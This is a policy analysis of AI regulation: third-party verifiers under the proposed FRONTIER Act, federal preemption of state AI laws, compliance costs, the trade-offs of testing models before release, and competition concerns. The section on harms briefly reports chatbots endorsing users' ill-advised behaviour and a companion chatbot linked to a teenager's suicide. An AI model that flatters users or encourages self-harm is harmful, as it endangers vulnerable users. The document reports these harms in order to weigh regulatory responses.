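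Paid verifiers also depend on the companies they judge. Probably fewer than ten developers are large enough to need one under the FRONTIER Act. If there were six, each would account for a sixth of the verifiers' business on average, and a verifier known to be strict could lose its clients quickly. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department. It bars developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result of the annual compliance audit, but a developer can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

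The main penalty for a careless verifier is losing its licence if models it approved turn out to be too dangerous. It keeps the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This is fair, but it encourages verifiers to protect themselves with long lists of recommendations. Injured people could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct, with a high standard of proof. This much immunity gives verifiers less reason to be careful, but without some immunity few firms might accept the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them.

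Changing who chooses and pays the verifier would remove much of the conflict of interest. A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, tested this with pollution auditors. Factories usually picked and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Under the reform, the organisers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. Random assignment and a central fund would be just as easy to set up for AI, but rechecking would be harder because a model's safety is much harder to measure than smoke.

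Verification would start late in any case. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year to comply after Commerce licensed the first suitable verifier. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027 and Commerce licensed a verifier on the day its rules were due, the requirement might not apply until late August 2028. At the recent pace, the best score on Epoch's index would rise by about 21 points between those dates, more than the 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra.

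The Federation of American Scientists suggests a third kind of tester for the executive order's cyber assessments: federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' fees. Government agencies would still make the final decision, but the NSA would no longer be the only body checking models against its own standard. These centres could start sooner than newly licensed verifiers. However, they rely on Defense Department money, so they are better suited to judging foreign threats and hacking than to criticising the military's own use of a model.

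For a strict tier with a handful of models, a mix of government and private testing seems better than either alone. Government testers or the research centres should handle tests for weapons and advanced hacking, where the questions and results have to stay secret. Private verifiers could examine company records, safeguards and day-to-day conduct if an agency assigns and pays them. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful. Testers could start now with the access companies already give voluntarily, even without any power over a release. A later law could attach consequences to their findings.

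## What deregulation means for everything below the line

A government can regulate ordinary AI lightly in four ways. It can repeal rules that apply only to AI, delay them, forbid lower levels of government to make them (preemption), or decline to write any. People call all four deregulation, but they affect a small software company differently. Repeal ends a duty, while a delay leaves the company preparing for a deadline that may move again. Preemption protects it from rules made by fifty state legislatures but not from rules made by Congress. If Congress declines to act, the states can still write their own rules.

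In 2026, Colorado came close to repealing its 2024 AI Act, which would have required companies to take reasonable care that systems for important decisions, such as hiring, did not discriminate. In May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

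The European Union delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier moved them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Although the law was meant to reduce the regulatory burden, it also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

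### The laws that would remain

Whichever course a government takes, laws that never mention AI still apply to it.

| General law | An AI example | Where it struggles |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A cloned voice persuades an employee to transfer money | Police may never find the criminal |
| Product liability | A chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself | Courts have not settled when a chatbot's words count as a defect |
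| Discrimination | Screening software rejects older applicants | Applicants rarely learn why they failed |
| Sector rules | Software reads medical scans | A general chatbot that gives medical advice may fall outside them |

Most preemption proposals would keep these laws. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), states could keep enforcing laws that do not single out AI developers, and could apply consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal and privacy law to people and companies that use AI. The bill grew out of a June draft that would have doubled the fines for several kinds of fraud when criminals use AI (ABA Banking Journal, *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI*, 2026).

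But general laws protect people only if someone enforces them. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group more than another, which is how biased software usually works. Victims and states can still sue under many of these laws, but they have to find the bias themselves.

### How Washington has tried to override the states

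The first and broadest attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation, which Republicans put into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill, in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection but also sees persistent pressure to centralise power at the states' expense.

The pressure returned within months, when Trump urged Republicans in November 2025 to put a ban on state AI rules in the annual defence bill or pass it separately, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the attempt to use the defence bill also failed.

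Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states that have "onerous" AI laws with the loss of some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

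None of these documents is a statute, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. But the administration may not need to win in court. Colorado rewrote its AI Act before any judge had ruled on lawsuits against it from xAI and the Justice Department. Other states have resisted more. Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, despite a veto request from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies.

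The Great American AI Act, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, was narrower than the moratorium. It would have frozen state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but left states free to regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the freeze would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI content, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

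The line between development and use is hard to draw. A state law forbidding chatbots to encourage self-harm seems to regulate use, but a developer might be able to comply only by changing how it trains the model. A group of 203 state legislators from both parties warned Congress that the industry would exploit the clause in court to get state measures struck down. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that the group consisted of 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent.

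The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, narrowed the clause again. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reports. The sponsors evidently mean to block existing state laws too, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names some as targets. But the word "new" could seem to spare laws already in force, so courts would have to interpret it. The part on incident reports is headed "Frontier AI incident reporting", but it covers safety or security incidents involving "an AI model", and a company could argue that this includes small models.

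Trahan's November revision would turn the clause into floor preemption. Someone would then have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. If a federal law gave every frontier developer 15 days to report an incident, and a state law gave only the largest developers three days, the state law would set a shorter deadline but cover fewer developers.

### The state laws at stake

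Section 9(b) targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which deal with frontier models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft took many of its safety provisions from these state laws. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Opponents of state regulation have sometimes opposed rules for the upper tier too, as they did with HB 286, a Utah bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia. It covered only developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heaviest duties fell on those earning at least $500 million a year. These companies would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. They would also have needed child protection plans for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access.

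In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it. He may get a different reception, because officials have changed their tone since Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April (Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

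The federal proposals look odd beside the two-tier policy:

| Proposal | State rules for frontier models | State rules for other AI | Federal safety checks in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 2025 | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years | None |
| Executive Order 14365 | Open to lawsuits and loss of federal money | The same | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | Blocked for three years | Blocked if they regulate how developers build models | Outside audits of large frontier developers |
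| FRONTIER Act, July text | Blocked in three areas | Mostly kept | Verification of the largest developers |
| FRONTIER Act, November outline | Stricter ones kept | Mostly kept | Verification, with more reports and audits |
| A two-tier law | Could go either way | Blocked or limited | Tests before release |

The moratorium would have deregulated the lower tier without creating a strict one. The FRONTIER Act would create something like a strict tier but do little to deregulate anything else. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill lets smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape". The bill does add almost no federal rules for small firms, but a start-up that sells hiring software in twenty states would face the same state laws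 as before.

Another federal bill, described in the National Law Review, is even further from the two-tier policy. It would override state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models and require regular bias audits of AI in areas such as education and employment.

### What light rules would save

The best economic argument for light rules is that much of the cost of compliance is the same for a firm of any size. A company with ten employees needs roughly the same legal advice about a new statute as one with a thousand, but has far less revenue to pay for it. In its 2021 assessment of the planned AI Act, the European Commission estimated that for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to build, compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and checks by an outside body another €3,000 to €7,500, or 5 to 9 per cent of the system's cost in total. A supporting study estimated that a company without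 a quality management system would spend a further €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up. For a small firm with one product, that could exceed the cost of the product. These were forecasts, and nobody can check them against experience until the delayed duties apply.

Privacy law has a longer record. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied the Google Play store before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. It estimated that the regulation drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Many of the lost apps would never have found users, but developers can't tell in advance which will succeed, so some valuable ones were probably among them. The study is a serious warning about broad rules that apply to small firms, but it is weaker evidence about narrow rules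 or laws with exemptions by size.

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, estimates the share of their wage bill that American businesses spend on complying with regulations. The share peaked at workplaces with around 500 employees. It was probably lower at smaller workplaces partly because many rules exempt the smallest businesses. A legislature could therefore protect start-ups with exemptions while keeping the rules for bigger companies, although this would give firms a reason to stay small.

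A second argument is that state laws multiply these costs. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The larger number overstates the burden, because nobody has to comply with a bill that fails, and almost nine in ten did not become law that year. Even the 131 can't be added up as if each imposed the same work. What matters to a company is how much of the work for one state it can reuse in the next:

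total cost = F × [1 + (k − 1)(1 − s)]

A firm's total compliance cost depends on the cost of complying with the first state's law, the number of states with such a law, and the share of the work that carries over from one state to another. Suppose the first law costs a firm $50,000 and 20 states have such a law. If 90 per cent of the work carries over, the total is $145,000. If only half does, it is $525,000. States could save firms a great deal of money by copying each other's definitions and forms, without any action by Congress.

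Companies can also comply more easily with laws that differ than with laws that contradict each other. California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report most critical safety incidents and New York gives it 72 hours, so a developer that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, gave a harder example on a panel in December. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict collecting or keeping the personal information needed to do it. A company might be able to comply with both by checking a user's age and deleting the data at once, but it would probably want a lawyer to confirm that. Schruers added that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

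CCIA's largest number is much weaker evidence. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which he expects because companies would adopt AI faster. Spread over ten years, that is $56 billion a year. Federal revenue is roughly 17 per cent of GDP, so the economy would have to be about $330 billion larger in an average year:

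extra GDP ≈ $56 billion / 0.17 ≈ $330 billion

That is around 1 per cent of the American economy. Removing state AI laws could produce such a gain only if they were holding back adoption on a very large scale, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also doesn't support the FRONTIER Act's version of preemption, which would leave most state rules on the use of AI in place.

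### Harms that need no superhuman model

Critics of deregulation reply that systems far below any frontier threshold are already hurting people. In September 2025, parents whose children had died by suicide testified about chatbots before a Senate committee. Two months later, the psychologist Marlynn Wei told a House committee that chatbots endorse users' ill-advised behaviour 50 per cent more than people would. A chatbot can do this damage without any special ability, just by being agreeable and available at night.

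In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which criminals used AI to imitate his colleagues. Fraud was already illegal, so a new AI law would have helped only if it had made the tools harder to misuse or the criminals easier to trace.

The tutoring company iTutorGroup used software so simple that it barely counts as AI to automatically reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. More than 200 qualified applicants lost out, according to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The discrimination came to light after a rejected applicant reapplied with a more recent date of birth and got an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. Existing law worked in this case, but only because an applicant ran her own experiment. Software that learns a subtler bias from past hiring decisions would be much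 harder to catch this way, which is why critics want companies to test such systems and tell applicants about them.

Many ordinary systems can also cause harm in combination. Suppose ten employers each use a different screening program, and each program wrongly rejects 20 per cent of good applicants. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten employers buy the same program and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is one in five. An inspector who examined any single employer would find a 20 per cent error rate in both cases. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers can make worse hires overall when they share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their separate methods. No capability test on a frontier model would reveal this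 problem, and discrimination law may not cover it if the people rejected belong to no protected group.

These examples give good reason to doubt that danger rises steadily with capability, but they don't show that every AI rule is justified. Supporters of the two-tier policy can reply that such harms are limited and reversible enough for society to learn from experience, and that courts can handle them under existing law. Children's use of chatbots is a fair test of that reply, because a death can't be reversed.

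### One death under existing law

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Florida had no law about companion chatbots, so her lawyers relied on general law, including product liability, negligence and a statute against unfair and deceptive business practices.

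The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims go ahead. She allowed the product liability claims where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That autumn, as more families sued and politicians demanded action, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

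General law gave the family a way to hold the company to account without a new statute, and it put pressure on the company to change its product. But the change came roughly 21 months after the death. Because the case never reached a verdict or an appeal, the next family may have to argue again that a chatbot is a product. Other companies learned that they might face a lawsuit, but not which precautions a court would consider sufficient.

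California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, sets out some of this in advance for operators of companion chatbots. They need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and they must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. These duties cost little compared with a frontier safety case, and they apply however much compute went into the model. The ten-year moratorium would probably have blocked SB 243 because the law singles out AI systems. The FRONTIER Act would not block it, since it leaves states free to protect minors.

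Existing law is therefore only partly sufficient. It can work when a harm is visible and the victim's family has the means to sue. But when a danger is already well known, it makes little sense to wait for each company to lose a lawsuit. A short, specific rule can protect a small firm's users and spare the firm some legal uncertainty.

### Preemption in exchange for testing

The obvious compromise is for the industry to accept federal tests or audits and for the states to give up some of their power. Both sides could prefer this to what they have now, because the industry would get one set of rules and safety groups would get duties that apply to frontier developers nationwide. But each side would rather get the other's concession without making its own, and each worries that it will concede and get nothing in return.

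If preemption came first, state laws could lose their force on the day the president signed the bill, while Commerce still had to write rules and license verifiers. On the earlier timetable for the FRONTIER Act, verification might not start until about 18 months after enactment. If a three-year freeze on state laws began at once, about half of it would pass before the main federal check applied. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said on the December panel. A later administration might also leave the federal duties unenforced, and the states could do nothing to replace them.

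If testing comes first, companies would have to comply with the federal law, and states could still add their own requirements. Safety groups would have less reason to support preemption later because they would already have national rules. Floor preemption may not satisfy the industry either, because a company that sells nationally would still have to track legislation in every state.

The experts and lobbyists disagree less than their slogans suggest. Schruers says he wants a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which opposed the June draft, told Roll Call that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. Bullock called that draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety,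 but thought that, as written, its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

A law could reduce the fear of going first by making each half depend on the other. For instance, federal law could preempt state audit rules only once a licensed verifier had begun work at each company that needs one. If Commerce missed its deadlines or stopped enforcing the federal duties, the state rules would automatically take effect again. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft partly linked the two halves, since its audit and transparency duties would have expired with the freeze after three years unless Congress renewed them. Matching the end dates protects both sides when the deal ends, but the start dates matter more to the states.

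Even this bargain would cover only the strict tier. To get light rules for everything else, supporters of the two-tier policy would have to ask states to stop regulating hiring software, chatbots and other everyday uses, which state politicians hear the most complaints about. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65 per cent of Americans and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Supporters could more realistically ask for common definitions and small-firm exemptions, while leaving the general laws and protections for children in place.

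Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees an opening for light regulation because any bill from the new Democratic majorities has to survive Trump's veto. But Trump can't veto state laws. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. None of the three speakers on the December panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. If it doesn't, the states will keep deciding how much regulation the lower tier gets.

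## The costs of strict testing and the replies

Testing before release delays access to a finished model. In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. OpenAI objected that withholding advanced tools from businesses and security teams leaves critical infrastructure more vulnerable, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). If OpenAI is right, delay reduces safety as well as costing money, since a model that helps criminals find flaws in software can also help the software's owners fix them.

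### What a month of delay is worth

Supporters of testing reply that a delay can be worth its cost. A test that takes d days is worth it if:

(chance of a dangerous flaw) × (chance the test finds it) × (loss avoided) > d × (daily benefit of release)

In a hypothetical case, a test delays a model's release by 30 days, and the public would gain $100 million from each day of use, so the delay costs $3 billion. A dangerous flaw would cause a $1 trillion loss, and the test has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. Testing a model that has the flaw saves $500 billion on average, so the test breaks even if the chance of a flaw is 0.6 per cent, or about one model in 167.

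| Assumptions (all invented) | Cost of delay | Average saving if there is a flaw | Break-even chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basic case | $3 billion | $500 billion | 0.6% |
| The test takes 60 days | $6 billion | $500 billion | 1.2% |
| Testers wrongly hold one safe model in ten for another 90 days | $3.9 billion | $500 billion | 0.78% |
| Trusted partners get 40% of the benefit during the test | $1.8 billion | $500 billion | 0.36% |
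| Rivals' models supply 90% of the benefit | $0.3 billion | $500 billion | 0.06% |
| Rivals supply 90% of the benefit, and their models would cause 90% of the loss anyway | $0.3 billion | $50 billion | 0.6% |
| The worst possible loss is $1 billion | $3 billion | $0.5 billion | The test never pays |

A staged release answers part of OpenAI's objection, because some defenders can use the model while testing continues. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 this way. McNeal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Altman told staff the government was "approving access customer by customer". But a small firm that writes software for hospitals may need the model as much as a large bank does, and is less likely to be approved.

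If a rival already sells a similar model, the public loses little by waiting, though the developer may lose a lot of customers. Companies therefore have reason to overstate how much a delay would hurt the public. But the rival's model may be just as dangerous, and then testing only one of the two prevents much less harm. In the table, the smaller loss from waiting and the smaller benefit from testing cancel out exactly, so the break-even chance returns to 0.6 per cent.

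The last row supports the two-tier policy. If a model could cause at most $1 billion in damage, a month's delay would cost more than the test could save, even if the model was certain to have a flaw. The same reasoning favours a small strict tier. Epoch's projection implies about 57 new models a year above 10^26 FLOP. If each had the same daily benefit, testing them all would break even only if the tests found a trillion-dollar flaw about once every three years. Testing six models a year would break even with one such flaw every 28 years.

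Nobody knows the chance of a flaw. In the basic case, the 30-day hold is justified if that chance is one in a hundred but not if it is one in a thousand. Most of the disagreement about delay is about this probability and the size of the loss.

### What drug approval delays, catches and misses

Drug regulators have much more experience with this trade-off. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on most new drugs within about a year of an application, or eight months for priority drugs, after the manufacturer has spent years on trials. A 30-day review is much shorter, but AI models also go out of date much faster than drugs. If a model is its developer's best for six months, a 30-day review takes up about a sixth of that time, whereas a one-year drug review takes up about a twelfth of the 12 or so years for which a patent typically protects the drug's sales.

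Slow drug approval can kill people. In the late 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to review a new drug. A 1992 law let it charge manufacturers fees and hire more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access had given patients the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 more years of life. They put the loss from drugs that later proved unsafe at no more than about 56,000 years. These gains came from faster reviews, so they support hiring enough testers rather than dropping the tests.

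AI testers would also need staff before the models arrive. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build this capacity now, at taxpayers' expense, while avoiding heavy rules in the short term. It would cover both voluntary and compulsory testing before release. Their plan costs companies little, but it doesn't protect anyone from a dangerous model until a government also has the authority to stop one.

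The best-known success of American drug approval depended on a reviewer who kept extending a deadline. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already used in Europe. At the time, approval was automatic after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the evidence inadequate and asked for more, which restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but few of them were American. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval.

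The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in November, would apply a similar default to AI. Developers would give the NSA access to a covered model for 30 days before release, and the agency could take another 30. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. The default protects companies if the agency never answers, but an agency with too few testers would let models through without a finished review.

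Testing before approval can fail to reveal dangers too. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 after a priority review. By the time Merck withdrew it in 2004, after a long trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, millions of people had taken it. Heart attacks are common, so doctors could not easily tell which ones the drug had caused. An AI model that slightly increased the number of successful frauds would be similarly hard to catch, because small tests often miss small effects.

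### Would a review hand the lead to China?

Horowitz told Altman on the podcast that early rules would damage America because China would not restrict itself in the same way. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, made a similar argument in July, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model topped a coding leaderboard. He said the United States could not risk slowing development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The argument is strongest when the dangerous capability is military, because American tests would not protect anyone from it if China developed it first.

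The measured gap between American and Chinese models gives some idea of how much a review would set back American developers. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models with earlier American ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. A 30-day review would therefore take up between a seventh and a quarter of the gap.

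That comparison probably overstates the harm to American developers, because the institute measured the gap between release dates. If an American company held a finished model for 30 days, the measured gap would shrink by 30 days even though neither country's laboratories had become better or worse. During the hold, the company's researchers and American agencies could use the model, and the company could keep training the next one. As long as development continued during each test, the delays would not add up, and the public would always be about a month behind the laboratory.

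A later American release would also delay any Chinese developers that rely on distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

In other ways the comparison understates the risk. UK AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the American lead in hacking seems to have shrunk. If the lead shrank to two months, a review with a 30-day extension would use it up. The institute also tested only hacking and only open-weight models, and it says the result can't be used to predict whether Chinese developers will match the large jumps that American models made in April.

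Other measurements disagree about the size of the gap and whether it is shrinking:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| UK AISI, DeepSeek V4-Pro on short hacking tasks | 5 months behind |
| CAISI, the same model in five fields | About 8 months behind |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on LiveBench | 3 per cent behind |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 on offensive hacking | Behind by a wide margin |

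CAISI reported a widening gap, but the Artificial Analysis index showed a steady one, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The 3 per cent figure, from Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4, a difference that cannot easily be converted into months. On the Artificial Analysis index, Xiaomi's MiMo was about 13 per cent behind Astra in September. A country can also be much further behind in skills that matter for security than in those that sell products. Kimi K3 topped the coding leaderboard but trailed badly at turning software flaws into attacks, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

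Price may do more than a month's delay to make customers switch to Chinese models. A 100-million-token run of UK AISI's network exercise cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. Since 2023, China has also required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, though officials have focused on political content rather than weapons or loss of control.

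The objection is much stronger against laws that slow development itself. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act, now a discussion draft, would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capability. It could also require human oversight strict enough to rule out fully automated AI research. A 30-day review delays each release by at most 30 days, but a limit on the rate of progress could set a developer back further every year that China didn't adopt one too.

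### Rules that only the largest companies can afford

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), suspects the leading AI companies of seeking rules that keep competitors out. "They’re asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", he said in September, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He said this was his personal opinion and did not name a company, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just asked for permission to discuss a slowdown with rivals. Ferguson also said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

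Ferguson's complaint was about companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. AI Central, a blog that shares his suspicion, gives a broader version, in which he called the companies' whole safety campaign a strategy to shut out competitors through compliance costs, but his quoted words don't go that far. Compulsory testing might even reduce the need for an exemption, because each company would wait for its own result instead of having to agree with its rivals on when to release. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that Ferguson also said in August that competition among model developers was "pretty ferocious" and that building a competitive model seemed to be getting cheaper. If he is right, a badly designed law could damage real competition.

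Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, makes the same charge against "Silicon Valley incumbents". He and Horowitz, whose firm invests in start-ups, have a commercial interest in light rules, and the large laboratories have an interest in rules that suit them. These motives are a reason to read a bill closely, but they aren't evidence of whether its tests would prevent a disaster.

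The fear is reasonable, because a safety case is another largely fixed cost of compliance. If one cost $20 million (an invented figure), it would take 2 per cent of the research budget of a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, but 40 per cent for one that spends $50 million. The obvious reply is to exempt smaller companies by setting thresholds. Baker Botts reports that the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would apply to a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. A start-up below both thresholds would pay nothing, while the incumbents would have to pay for tests and wait for the results.

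Besides the cost of testing, rules about how developers organise themselves could also favour incumbents. AI Central points out that the White House accord calls for internal monitoring, a verification team, an outside auditor and a board committee, all of which the signatories already have. The accord also mentions that such measures might later become law. If they did, the six signatories would have helped write rules they already met, while a challenger that crossed the threshold would have to set up all of these from scratch. Congress could avoid some of this advantage by specifying the result a developer must achieve and not how it organises itself.

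More companies can also cross a threshold over time even if nobody lowers it. A developer that spends $250 million on research this year and increases that by 60 per cent annually would pass $1 billion in three years. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing about compute thresholds, warn that a growing group of regulated companies would distract officials from the worst risks and make it harder for other businesses to use AI. A legislature might also lower the threshold after a frightening incident, and a company that had trusted a promise of exemption would have no legal protection against that.

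Lawmakers can also exempt a dangerous institution because it seems small beside much larger ones. After the financial crisis, American banks with more than $50 billion in assets faced stricter supervision. Smaller banks complained about the cost, and in 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review mostly blamed the bank's managers, but it also found that weaker standards and supervision had contributed. A threshold for AI could fail in the same way.

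The hardest case is a small developer whose model reaches a dangerous capability, because the full cost of a test might bankrupt it. Fees on the largest developers could pay for the test. The small developer would still have to wait, but it would not have to pay for a safety department to find out whether its model was dangerous.

### Continuous management instead of a single approval

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the software company Databricks, thinks governments are regulating the wrong thing. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, published in Fortune in May, Stoica (2026) argues that officials cannot anticipate or test every task, tool and setting in which people will use a general-purpose system, partly because some of those tools have not been invented yet. He would regulate AI as society regulates people,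 by punishing harmful acts, assigning liability and watching how systems behave in practice.

He calls the alternative an AI safety management system. It would rely on continuous, independent assessment of deployed systems, and duties would increase with a system's impact, autonomy and reach. Companies that monitored in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed problems quickly would get some legal protection. He also wants to keep the burden off start-ups and open-source developers.

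The comparison with people partly supports Stoica's opponents. Society does not imprison everyone who could commit a crime, but it does restrict access to explosives and plutonium before anyone misuses them, and it requires surgeons to have a licence before their first operation. Stoica accepts a similar precaution, since he wants testing before release as a baseline. He therefore disagrees with the two-tier policy mostly about how much weight to give a passed test. Waiting for evidence from real use is a poor plan if one undetected failure could kill thousands of people, and a company that caused $1 trillion in damage could not pay for it afterwards.

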